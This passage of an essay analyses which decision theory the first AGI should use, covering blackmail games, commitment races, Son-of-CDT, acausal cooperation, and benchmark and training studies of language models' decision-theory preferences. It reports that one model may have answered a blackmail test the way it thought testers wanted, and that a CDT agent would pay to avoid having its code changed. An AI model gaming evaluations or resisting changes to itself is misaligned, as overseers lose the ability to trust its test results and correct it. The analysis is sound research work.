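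Threats work similarly. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy AI $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The cautious researcher releases the virus only if sure the AI will pay. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases it. An LDT agent follows a policy of refusing, so the researcher never releases the virus.

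A CDT agent can also lose money without any threat. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagined a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each and lets a customer buy at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box the seller predicted the customer would not buy, and such predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain money, so a CDT customer thinks one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the customer buys it. But whichever box the customer buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so it is worth 75 cents, and the customer loses 25 cents on average.

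### When refusing is worse

LDT looks better in these examples partly because the blackmailers predict it well and leave it alone. Some blackmailers would threaten it anyway, by mistake or because they had decided to threaten everybody. Suppose the researcher always threatens an agent that would pay, and threatens an agent that would refuse with probability r. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs r × $150 million on average, so refusing is better only if r is below 2/3. An aligned AGI might face a threat to kill ten million people unless it gives up a little computing power. The concession is so small compared with the harm that refusing makes sense only if it prevents nearly all such threats.

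The philosopher William MacAskill gives a starker objection to FDT. An agent must choose between two boxes. The left box is free and the right one costs $100. A predictor who is almost never wrong has put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that the agent would choose the right one. The agent can see the bomb, and a note from the predictor confirms that it predicted the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because an agent with this policy almost never finds a bomb there and so usually saves $100. MacAskill finds this absurd, since the agent knows that the bomb is real.

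An FDT supporter would reply that agents who choose the left box do better on average. That is true, but it supports a claim about which agent to build, while MacAskill's objection is about what it is rational for an agent to do once it sees the bomb. Yudkowsky's argument with Cohen was about which agent to build, so the objection matters less there. The objection still shows that the better policy can be terrible in the rare cases where the prediction fails, and anyone building an AGI has to consider how rare those cases are.

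### Whether an LDT agent would demand nearly everything

A selfish LDT agent demands $9.99 from a CDT proposer that will predict the demand and give in, because asking for an even split would yield only $5. Two agents that both demanded $9.99 would never reach a deal, but LDT does not give an agent one rule for all opponents.

Yudkowsky has also described a fairer rule that protects a responder from greedy proposers. Suppose the responder thinks $5 of the $10 is fair. It accepts any offer of at least $5, and accepts a lower offer of x dollars with a probability slightly below 5/(10 − x). The proposer therefore expects slightly less than $5 from any unfair offer, and does better by offering $5. If it offers $3 and keeps $7, for example, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/7, so the proposer expects just under 7 × 5/7, or $5. If it offers one cent, the responder accepts about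 half the time, and the proposer again expects just under $5.

This rule wastes less than a flat refusal when agents disagree slightly about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely believes it deserves $5.50, it offers $4.50 and the responder accepts about 91% of the time. A CDT proposer would offer such a responder $5 and keep $5, so it would not lose nearly everything. But the rule covers only how an agent responds to offers, so it doesn't stop the same LDT agent from offering a CDT responder one cent.

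How much a CDT agent loses therefore depends on what the LDT agent wants as well as on decision theory. An LDT agent that values fairness, or that expects others to punish it for exploiting weaker agents, may offer an even split, but a selfish one that expects no punishment has no reason to.

Two LDT agents can also do badly against each other. Exact copies can agree by reasoning as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but if the agents differ, each one's best rule depends on the other's, and LDT does not determine whose rule comes first. An agent that commits to demanding $9.99 before examining its opponent may win, because an opponent that then examines it will see that giving in is the only way to get anything. Both therefore have a reason to commit early, when they know least, which Kokotajlo calls the commitment races problem. If they commit to incompatible demands, they get nothing, or they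 go to war if that is what they were bargaining to avoid.

Wei Dai described a subtler way to lose in the thread that preserved the 2018 exchange. An AI can weaken its position by simulating another agent for too long, because this gives the other agent an incentive to commit to accepting only deals in its own favor. Dai considered such mistakes more dangerous than an AI simply settling on CDT. If he is right, the first AGI's designers would need not only to choose LDT but also to know when the AGI should stop thinking about its opponent and commit.

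A CDT agent also values commitments that cause others to behave differently, so in a commitment race, a first AGI using CDT could commit itself to fair deals years before a rival existed to make demands. This would seem to favor Cohen if rivals respected the commitment, but an LDT rival might ignore it. Whether it would is the question behind the dispute about Son-of-CDT.

### What a CDT agent turns itself into

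A CDT agent that can rewrite itself usually has good reasons to stop using CDT. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a CDT agent knows that somebody will soon copy it and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If the agent changes nothing, both will defect and it will get a payoff of 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with the copy, the copy will inherit the rewrite, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends making it.

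If the agent waits until after the copying, CDT recommends no change. Rewriting itself could no longer cause the copy to cooperate, so the agent expects that it would only become easy to exploit. The copy reasons in the same way, and both defect, even though their goals and intelligence have not changed.

From this, Soares and Fallenstein derive a general description of Son-of-CDT. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t chooses a successor that always does what would have been best, judged by the causal effects of a choice at t. The successor does well when others base their predictions on its new code, because the rewrite causes those predictions. For instance, it handles the virus threat if the researcher obtains its code after the rewrite. It does badly when others base their predictions on its earlier code or on purely logical reasoning about CDT agents, because the rewrite does not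 cause those predictions. For the same reason, it would not cooperate with copies too far away for the rewrite to affect.

In a variation on the virus example, the researcher steals the AI's original code, and the AI can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The AI would do best to make itself refuse all such demands, because the researcher could deduce this from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on the stolen code, which its rewrite cannot change. If the researcher has predicted that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and paying is cheaper than refusing. It therefore declines the rewrite. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid being changed in this way.

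### Whether the weakness is inherited

A small game shows how a successor could inherit its parent's weakness, as Yudkowsky claimed, even if the parent builds it before any other AGI exists. The CDT agent chooses between a firm successor, which refuses to take less than $5, and a soft one, which takes whatever it can get. A later LDT agent can respect a firm successor, or it can demand $9.99 from every successor. The successor and the LDT agent get:

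| CDT agent builds | LDT agent respects firmness | LDT agent always demands $9.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A firm successor | $5 and $5 | nothing and nothing |
| A soft successor | $0.01 and $9.99 | $0.01 and $9.99 |

If the CDT agent expects the LDT agent to respect firmness, it builds a firm successor and the LDT agent gets $5. If it expects the LDT agent to demand $9.99 whether or not the successor is firm, it builds a soft one, because one cent is better than nothing, and the LDT agent gets $9.99. An LDT agent that expects the CDT agent to predict it correctly therefore does better by ignoring firmness. The CDT agent could avoid this if it were the kind of agent that would build a firm successor whatever it expected, because demanding $9.99 would then be pointless. But it does not think its choice affects the LDT agent's policy.

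Yudkowsky's claim is therefore coherent, but it requires more than Soares and Fallenstein established. In their stolen-code example, the prediction rests on code that exists before the AI can rewrite itself. In Cohen's scenario, the CDT agent chooses its successor before anyone builds the LDT agent. If the LDT agent only examines the successor and responds to it, the choice of successor causes that response, so the CDT agent will choose a firm one. The successor inherits the weakness only if the LDT agent looks beyond the successor's code and bases its policy on how the original CDT agent would have reacted to that policy.

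The greedy policy is a gamble for the LDT agent, because the CDT agent may predict it wrongly and build a firm successor by mistake, perhaps because it has to guess about a rival that does not exist yet. If this happens with probability w, the greedy policy is worth $9.99 × (1 − w), compared with $5 from respecting firmness, so it is better only if w is below about one half. Whether an LDT agent would accept those odds might depend on how well it could model the first AGI's original reasoning.

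Cohen's objection that the offspring are hard to identify is strongest if ancestry determines who counts as offspring. At least one human has presumably already followed CDT, so every later agent would be a target, even an LDT agent whose programmer had a CDT ancestor.

Soares and Fallenstein's description supports Yudkowsky's reply that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm. It gives a rule for choosing the successor once the time of the rewrite and the agent's view of causes and effects are fixed. Cohen was still right that the result depends on facts about the world. A CDT agent that expects to meet only agents that respect firmness will build a quite different successor than a CDT agent that expects to meet greedy LDT agents.

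But the LDT agent may only need to know whether its own policy influenced the design of the agent it is facing, not who that agent's ancestors were. The $9.99 demand succeeds if the builder made a soft successor because it predicted the demand, but it gains nothing if the builder would have made a firm agent anyway, as an LDT programmer with a CDT grandparent might. This test answers Cohen's example, but it is hard to apply because it requires knowing what the builder would have done if it had predicted a different policy.

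If the successor hid its history, as Linda Linsefors suggested, the LDT agent would have to treat all firm agents alike. Suppose a share s of the agents it might meet come from CDT builders that would give in to a greedy policy, and the rest stay firm whatever the LDT agent does. Demanding $9.99 from everyone earns $9.99 × s on average, while respecting firmness earns $5, so the demand makes sense only if s is above about one half. If most powerful agents are not descended from CDT agents, hiding among them would protect the successor well.

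The first AGI would have few others to hide among. Its makers, and perhaps much of the world, would know what it was and when it was built, and its makers might keep copies of its original code. A challenger could come from the same company, or from a government that had stolen the code. The AGI could try to destroy every record of its origins, but if it were powerful enough to do this, it might also be able to prevent the challenger. Linsefors's reply is therefore weaker for a famous first AGI than for one of many AIs, although the makers could help by keeping the original code secret.

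The successor should do well against later agents that judge it by what it has become. It is vulnerable to a selfish LDT agent that knows how it began, can model the original's reasoning, and will risk getting nothing. This makes it less safe than Cohen's opening claim required, though harder to exploit than Yudkowsky suggested. Such challengers may be rare, but a designer could remove this weakness by starting with something better than CDT.

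### Which theory current models favor

So far we have assumed that the first AGI starts with CDT. Today's language models have no decision theory written into their code, but researchers can ask them what they would do and which theory they prefer.

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for testing AI models on decision theory, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, it contains 407 questions with correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, and 130 about the model's own attitudes. One attitude question concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. EDT and LDT recommend taking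 only the closed box. CDT recommends taking both, because the player's choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

In the 2024 results, models that understood decision theory better also tended to agree more with EDT and less with CDT. Models have improved a lot since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions that have a correct answer right, while random guessing would score 40%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are versions of the same model, confirms the earlier pattern and reports that agreement with EDT rose when models used more computation to answer.

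The benchmark measures only agreement with EDT or CDT, and EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of its questions. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 cases in which Mythos 5 had explicitly considered what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave the answer both recommended. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. This suggests the model leans towards FDT, although no expert had checked whether it was right about what FDT recommends. In one blackmail case, it recognized the problem from the literature and considered which answer was expected, so it may have given the answer it thought the testers wanted.

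The evidence about another Claude model, Opus 4.7, is less clear. *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, a commentary on that earlier Anthropic release, includes a benchmark creator's breakdown of 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT recommend the same thing on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT cannot explain those disagreements. Another member of the team doubts that FDT clearly differs from a version of EDT that also chooses policies in advance. If so, asking which of the two a model prefers may reveal little about how it would behave.

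### Training a model towards CDT

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026) tested whether training can change these preferences in Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters wrote 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma, with settings such as rival market stalls and fishing boats, and avoided words like "defect" or "decision theory". In the basic version, each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A player that defected against a cooperator got 2 points, and the cooperator lost 1. In some versions, the reward for defecting against a cooperator was 10 points.

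The model answered each prompt 16 times per round, and the experimenters graded each answer by its average score against the other 15. They then made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 90% of a very large group cooperates. A cooperator expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8 points, and a defector expects 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The average is 0.9, so the training encourages defection, even though the model would score 1 if it always cooperated and 0 if it always defected. The training has the same flaw as a CDT agent, because it rewards each answer as if the others were fixed.

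Kimi learned to defect, as expected. More interestingly, its stated opinions changed too. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before training. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way, a net change in about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. When asked 20 times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, Kimi never answered yes before training but did so 18 times afterwards.

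Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the experimenters did not train, each chose FDT all 100 times they were asked which decision theory is correct. This is strong evidence of what those models say when asked directly, but much weaker evidence of how they would bargain, because a model could endorse FDT and still accept one cent. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal 2026 poll, found that the major models all took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. It suggests that they may have learned the answer from people who write about decision theory online, many of whom reject CDT.

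The experimenters had no good estimate of how large the effect they found in Kimi would be in practice. They chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe, and think it very unlikely that a company would train its models on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more realistic training with many AIs, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier, and developers might easily override it, but there might also be far more of that training.

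Defecting in these games also may not have been a mistake. Kimi's answers are partly random, so two copies can choose differently. Suppose an EDT agent thinks its own probability of cooperating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it cooperates, the chance that its copy does too is 2/3, and if it defects, the chance is 1/3. With the basic payoffs, cooperating is then worth 1/3 of a point and defecting 2/3, so even an EDT agent defects. Several commenters who generally prefer LDT thought an LDT agent would defect here too. Kimi's opinions did shift, but the training may have taught it to associate defection with CDT more than to reason causally.

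Commercial training could push the other way. Companies want copies of their models to cooperate, and can encourage this by rewarding a whole team for its joint result. One commenter expected this to produce something like Son-of-CDT, because companies profit when their own AIs cooperate but have no commercial reason to care about more exotic cases. Another thought that models would learn to reject CDT, because most of the arguments they have read for cooperating with a copy come from rival decision theories. If the first commenter is right, the first AGI could cooperate perfectly with its own copies and still be vulnerable to an LDT challenger that knew how the first AGI was trained.

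## Whether a better decision theory adds anything once challengers are ruled out

Cohen's fifth premise is that where no challenger is possible, a decision theory better than CDT gains nothing. A simple formula, which neither Cohen nor Yudkowsky used, separates the two ways in which this could be wrong:

G = qD + B

G is the gain from giving the first AGI a better decision theory, as a share of the value the future could have. A challenger arises anyway with probability q, and D is the loss to that challenger that a better theory would prevent. B is the gain from a better theory in dealings with parties outside the reach of an AGI that controls Earth, such as alien civilizations. Cohen is right only if qD and B are both negligible.

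Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 1% and D is 90%. Then qD is 0.9% of the future's value, which is most of the less than 1% that Cohen's opening estimate left for all kinds of failure combined. D could also be much lower. In the earlier example of two AGIs that might fight a war, the first AGI would have 72% of all resources if the challenger took all the gains from peace, and 82% if they split those gains evenly. D is then 10%, and qD is 0.1%.

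Cohen's conclusion applies only once people know how to ensure that no challenger ever appears, which makes q close to zero by assumption. But for someone who gives each of the first three premises a probability of 80%, q could be as high as 49%. Even perfect control of Earth would leave B unchanged.

### Copies of the AGI

The first AGI would probably run as many copies, and CDT agents defect against their copies in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so an AGI may seem to need LDT just to cooperate with itself. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 discussion between researchers at MIRI and Open Philanthropy, MIRI's Abram Demski says a central insight of his colleagues' approach is to think as if you control all your instances, not just one.

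But the dilemma arises only because each player cares about its own payoff. If both copies want the total to be as large as possible, each judges the earlier game by the sum of the two payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 2 |

Cooperating now adds 1 to the total whatever the copy does, so a CDT agent cooperates.

The answer depends, as does the danger that copies become rivals, on whether a goal refers to the agent that has it. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls goals that do "indexical". An aligned AGI's goals should concern people instead, and all its copies would share them. Even the goal of doing what a particular president wants is the same for every copy, because it refers to the same president.

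As one exception, Oesterheld notes that agents with the same values may still fail to coordinate. For example, two copies of an agent that cannot communicate might each have to choose between a joint project, worth 10 to their shared goal if both choose it and nothing otherwise, and a safe project, worth 3 for each copy that chooses it. If an agent thinks its copy will choose the joint project with probability p, it expects a total of 10p + 3(1 − p) from choosing the joint project and 3p + 6(1 − p) from choosing the safe one, so the joint project is better if p is above 30%. A CDT agent that starts with p below 30% chooses the safe project, its copy does the same, and they get 6 in total. An LDT agent reasons that both will make the same choice, so it chooses the joint project, and they get 10.

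An AGI that uses CDT can easily avoid this loss by adopting a rule for such cases before it copies itself. Copies therefore add very little to B.

### Civilizations it might meet in space

Control of Earth would not stop other civilizations from building AGIs, and the first AGI might eventually meet them.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when we might meet aliens. It models "grabby" civilizations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep civilizations like ours from arising there.

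The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. If life has to pass through n very unlikely steps to become advanced, the chance that it has done so by time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With n = 6, doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely. Most advanced life should therefore appear much later than we did, on planets that stay habitable for far longer than Earth. Grabby civilizations would explain why we are early, because once they have filled the universe, a civilization like ours can no longer arise.

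If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, we should see large altered regions in the sky. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that these civilizations, if they exist, expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. At that speed, their light would reach us only shortly before they did. Hanson and colleagues estimate from their model that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

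These figures depend on the assumptions that our date is typical of when grabby civilizations begin and that their regions look different from empty space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the second assumption, arguing that machines might spread through space without doing anything conspicuous. If so, we can infer less from an empty-looking sky about how near such civilizations are.

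Read literally, Cohen's condition would be impossible to meet if such aliens existed, because nobody on Earth can ensure that "nothing that can challenge it ever gets made" if a distant civilization made a challenger long ago. Cohen was presumably thinking of rivals built on Earth, but an AGI that expands into space would eventually have to deal with alien rivals too.

CDT would probably do less harm in a meeting with aliens than in one with a rival on Earth. The AGI would have millions of years to modify itself to hold firm, and the aliens would have no witnesses or stolen code to reveal that it had started with CDT. They might still guess this from experience of how young civilizations usually build their first AGIs.

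The stakes could still be large, because the two civilizations would have no higher authority to settle their disputes. Bostrom cites a model by Hanson in which, without a singleton, colonizers race each other through space and burn up resources they could have shared. If there is a 50% chance of such a meeting, and a worse decision theory would make the AGI lose 2% of its resources in the settlement, the expected loss is 1%, slightly more than the 0.9% from challengers on Earth.

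### Cooperation without contact

Most civilizations in a very large universe would never meet. Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that they could still cooperate acausally, meaning that agents that cannot affect each other benefit because their decisions are correlated.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering, and its world has little suffering left. It can either reduce suffering by one more unit or build a happy society that makes interesting art, which would create 100 units of value for distant agents who care about other things. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about interesting art has nearly all it can use, but its world is full of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two agents think alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too. The agents who receive help don't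 need to be able to return it, because the helper benefits from what similar agents do elsewhere.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works out when such a trade pays. When the number of civilizations is very large, what an agent does at home hardly matters compared with what all the others do. Let p be the probability that a distant agent has the other goal, and let each agent give up 1 unit of its own goal to create 100 units of the other's. The agent gains when agents with the other goal cooperate, and loses when distant agents with its own goal do, so cooperation pays if

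100p > 1 − p

This is true whenever p is above about 1%. If everyone has the same goal, p is zero and no trade is possible. The gains also shrink as p falls. In one of Treutlein's models, they are roughly proportional to p², so halving p cuts them to about a quarter.

A CDT agent would gain none of this, because its helping does not cause distant agents to help. Its successor would not gain it either, because the rewrite cannot affect those agents. If Oesterheld is right, B could be much larger than any realistic value of qD.

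### Doubts about acausal cooperation

The correlation between civilizations may be too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique of Bostrom's ideas about distant civilizations, warns that radically different civilizations might use different decision theories and be unable to model each other reliably. In the example above, suppose an agent's cooperation makes agents with the other goal only 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, while agents with its own goal always do as it does. The condition becomes 0.01 × 100p > 1 − p, so p has to be above 50% rather than 1%.

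Oesterheld replies that in a large enough universe, some agents surely think about these problems as we do. They must also want something different from us, or there is nothing to trade. He thinks this is possible because how well an agent reasons does not determine what it wants. That seems right in principle, but nobody has a good way to measure the correlation. In the 2021 exchange, the philosopher Nick Beckstead asked how to estimate how many extra votes his candidate gets when he votes, given that some other voters think like him. Demski suggested asking how strongly their decisions correlate with his, after ignoring "some" relevant information. Demski admitted that the choice of what to ignore was ad hoc.

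Cooperating agents also have to settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein shows that to reach an outcome where no agent can do better without another doing worse, they must all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Oesterheld suggested putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that some choices of scale leave an agent worse off than if nobody cooperated, and prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the agents' gains. But a subgroup can sometimes do better by making its own compromise. It is also unclear which outcome the gains should be measured from if the agents never negotiate. An AGI would therefore need more than LDT to gain from this kind of cooperation.

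Whether acausal cooperation counts as a gain, and so as an objection to Cohen, depends on the evaluator's decision theory. Giving the first AGI LDT would not cause any distant AGI to help us, but it would cause ours to spend resources on strangers' goals. So under CDT, B is slightly negative and Cohen is right. Under EDT or LDT, B may be enormous, because our choice is connected with the choices of other builders in our position. Someone who was 10% confident in EDT or LDT might count a tenth of the possible gain, although philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to average across decision theories this way.

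The benefit also depends on what people value, because distant agents can help us only by changing things where they are. Someone who cares only about Earth and its descendants gains nothing from such help, whatever decision theory the AGI uses.

### Simulators

If our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it is also beyond the AGI's control. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom writes that a simulator would have continuous physical access to our world and could choose when it ends or whether anyone develops superintelligence in it. A simulator might choose not to interfere, for instance because interfering would defeat the simulation's purpose.

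A CDT agent could be vulnerable to threats from simulators. Suppose the first AGI thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is in a simulation whose owner will destroy 2,000 units of value unless the AGI gives up 1 unit. Refusing would lose 2 units on average, so a CDT agent gives up the 1 unit. An LDT agent might refuse, reasoning that nobody would bother to threaten an agent known to ignore threats.

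The threat could also come from an agent that isn't simulating us. Bostrom describes how powerful agents could influence places they do not control by basing their actions in places they do control on models of how others behave. For example, a distant civilization could run simulations of our AGI and punish the simulated versions for refusing its demands. The original AGI would then have a reason to obey, because it could not tell whether it was one of the simulations.

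This is the most speculative part of B. The AGI would have to guess what a simulator wanted, and simulators with opposite demands might roughly cancel out. A simulator powerful enough to rewrite the AGI would have no need to threaten it. As with ordinary threats, refusing is worse than giving in if the threats come anyway.

Bostrom puts more weight on cooperation than on threats. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, and that we have moral and prudential reasons to respect its norms. He suggests that the host may care more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about what its goals are, and that cooperativeness may depend partly on the AI's decision theory. If so, giving the first AGI the wrong theory could make it a poor partner for every other advanced civilization.

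*What can we say about the cosmic host* describes this argument as a ladder of assumptions, each depending on the ones below it. Five of these are that advanced civilizations are rational, that some can coordinate, that they have stable preferences about distant regions, that we have reason to follow some of those preferences, and that a superintelligence could discover them. If each has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. A chance this small may still deserve some attention if the stakes are high enough, but it is a weak basis for choosing how to build an AGI.

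### Whether a win is a threshold

Cohen's best reply to all of this is that an existential win is a threshold. Once humanity's long-term future is secure, a better deal with aliens would make that future richer but would not change whether we had won.

Bostrom's remarks on human values support this reply. He observes that people would much rather have a 100% chance of using one galaxy than a 1% chance of using a hundred, so most of what they want seems to need relatively few resources. By the lower of Hanson and colleagues' estimates, an expanding civilization ends up with about 100,000 galaxies. If our AGI lost 90% of those to a better bargainer, it would still have 10,000, far more than most people would know how to use.

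Not everyone's values work this way. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good would consider the loss of 90,000 galaxies a catastrophe. The reply is also weaker for threats than for lost trade. An AGI with plenty of resources can still suffer a terrible loss if another agent creates great suffering to pressure it, and the outcome could then no longer count as a win.

The reply also defends a narrower claim than Cohen's. Cohen wrote that there are "no additional gains" from a theory other than CDT, but a threshold implies only that additional gains do not affect whether we win. The narrower claim may be enough for deciding what to work on before anyone has built an AGI, provided that people can collect those gains later.

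### Gains that may be lost for good

If the AGI takes orders, people could secure the future first and give the AGI a better decision theory afterwards. This would be harder with an AGI that acts on its own judgment. A CDT agent sees acausal cooperation as a waste of resources, and in Soares and Fallenstein's stolen-code example, it would even pay to avoid changing its own program.

Alignment solves only part of this problem. An aligned AGI will be generous to distant strangers if people value that generosity for its own sake. But if people want to help strangers only to get help in return, an AGI that uses CDT may decline, because it will think that helping them won't bring help in return.

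Some gains also depend on acting before one knows too much. In counterfactual mugging, a case discussed in the 2021 exchange, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for, say, $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. After seeing heads, a CDT agent refuses, because paying can no longer bring it anything.

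A CDT agent that expects such coin tosses can rewrite itself in advance to pay, but it will not do this for coins that have already landed and predictions already made. Facts about how rich or powerful our part of the universe is may be like those coins, since they were settled long before anyone could build an AGI. A CDT agent and its successors would never honor the bargains they would have wanted to make before learning such facts, but an "updateless" agent could, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned them.

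Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary deals. Some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows the outcome. For example, suppose two groups each have an even chance of ending up with all the resources, and each group's utility is the square root of its share. Agreeing to split everything equally gives each a utility of about 0.71, while gambling gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to share. A CDT agent can make this kind of deal if both sides can bind themselves, but it has to do so before the outcome is known. An AGI that waits until it has won to consider such deals could therefore miss some that were worth making beforehand, even if nobody ever challenges it.

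Adopting a better decision theory too early is also risky. Kokotajlo points out in *The Commitment Races problem* that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Real agents cannot foresee all the consequences of those commitments, so they have to decide how long to think first. An AGI that hurried could lock in a mistake that a CDT agent would have remained free to correct.

### Reasons to study decision theory anyway

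Cohen wanted to decide how researchers should spend their time, and a positive G is not enough to settle that. Suppose a research program has a 5% chance of giving the first AGI a better decision theory, and the AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If G is 0.9%, the program adds 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9%, or about 0.02% of the future's value. Work on one of Cohen's preferred problems that raised the chance of alignment by 0.1 percentage points would add about 0.1%, more than four times as much. If G were 10%, the decision theory program would add 0.25%, more than the alignment work. These figures are invented, but they show that Cohen's priorities could be right even if premise 5 is false.

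The calculation counts only the benefit of putting a better theory into the machine. By Yudkowsky's argument about mergesort and quicksort, understanding LDT also helps people restrict a system that uses CDT. For example, a designer who has never heard of the threat from simulators might let a CDT system think freely about who could be simulating it, while one who has studied the threat would see a good reason to keep the system's attention on things nearby. This benefit is largest for a bounded AGI, and it does not depend on there being a challenger.

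Bensinger gives a more general reason, which is to clear up confusion about what good reasoning is. He says MIRI would be happy for an AGI to reason correctly by accident, as long as the result is safe and people can still understand the parts that matter for alignment.

The 2021 exchange shows how much confusion remains, even among people who reject CDT. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI separated three questions: whether an agent should think of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm that may run in many places, whether it should evaluate options as CDT or EDT does, and whether it should be updateless. Each question has two answers, so there are eight possible positions. The MIRI researchers largely agreed on the algorithm view, but Demski called the other two questions "live debates". Garrabrant partly believed that an updateless form of EDT is right for an ideal reasoner, but that a real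 agent that pretends to be ideal can cause a catastrophe.

It is hard to say how much our confusion about decision theory matters for safety. Clearing it up might reveal something important about how advanced AIs will behave, as probability theory did for reasoning under uncertainty, or it might matter only in strange cases that no early AGI will face. Bensinger's argument is a reason to explore decision theory, but it does not show that decision theory deserves more researchers than ontology identification, which also involves a basic confusion about how agents work.

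### Leaving the question to an AI

If the first AGI has no challengers, it will have plenty of time to work out decision theory. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2019 post *On the purposes of decision theory research* described an AI that others could exploit at first but that would repair the weakness within 100 years. The weakness would do no harm if nobody exploited it before then, and Cohen's third premise would guarantee that nobody did.

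But an AI needs a standard for deciding what counts as a repair, and a CDT agent uses CDT. In the LessWrong thread that preserved the 2018 exchange, one participant suggested that decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, so intelligent agents need not converge on the same one. Another thought this extremely unlikely, because greater intelligence should reliably lead an agent to cooperate with its copies. But a CDT agent that rewrites itself will cooperate only with copies that the rewrite can affect. Intelligent agents may therefore agree on most cases that arise on Earth but still disagree about distant agents, and most of B might lie in those distant cases.

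Yudkowsky was also skeptical of relying on AI to solve philosophical problems. In 2012 he wrote that people who cannot solve a philosophical problem usually do not know what procedure would solve it, so they have little reason to trust an AI's procedure. More computing power does not help if the procedure is wrong.

Dai draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. He doubts that people will solve decision theory definitively before they build a superintelligence, so he wants any such AI to be able to find and fix flaws in its own theory. Nobody has a formal definition of a flaw, and any definition might itself contain one, so checking a theory by hand can never rule out further mistakes. Dai compares this to factoring a large number, where looking for a good algorithm is easier than looking for the factors directly. In his analogy, the algorithm corresponds to an understanding of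 how to do philosophy well.

The commenter asked why people should trust an AI to remove flaws they cannot detect themselves. Dai answered that methods of doing philosophy may be more forgiving than decision theories. An AI could use a roughly sound method to improve that same method, but if it started with a roughly sound decision theory, it might never find the right one. He thinks humans plausibly have such a method, since they can notice that their own decision theory is wrong. This is only a guess, but it would explain how an AI could be excellent at most things and still get decision theory subtly wrong.

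Commitment races show how easily this can happen. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligence could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still thought the proposal might keep slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster. An AI that had already acted on the original argument might be unable to undo its commitment.

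The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that such work would help much with the first powerful systems. He expected developers to build them with machine learning without waiting for a theory of ideal reasoning, and thought researchers might not finish the theory in time anyway. He pointed out that updateless decision theory explained little about AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, two AI systems that had learned to play games. Another researcher replied that ordinary decision theory, game theory and probability theory had been very useful in building systems like these, so a successful new theory might be too.

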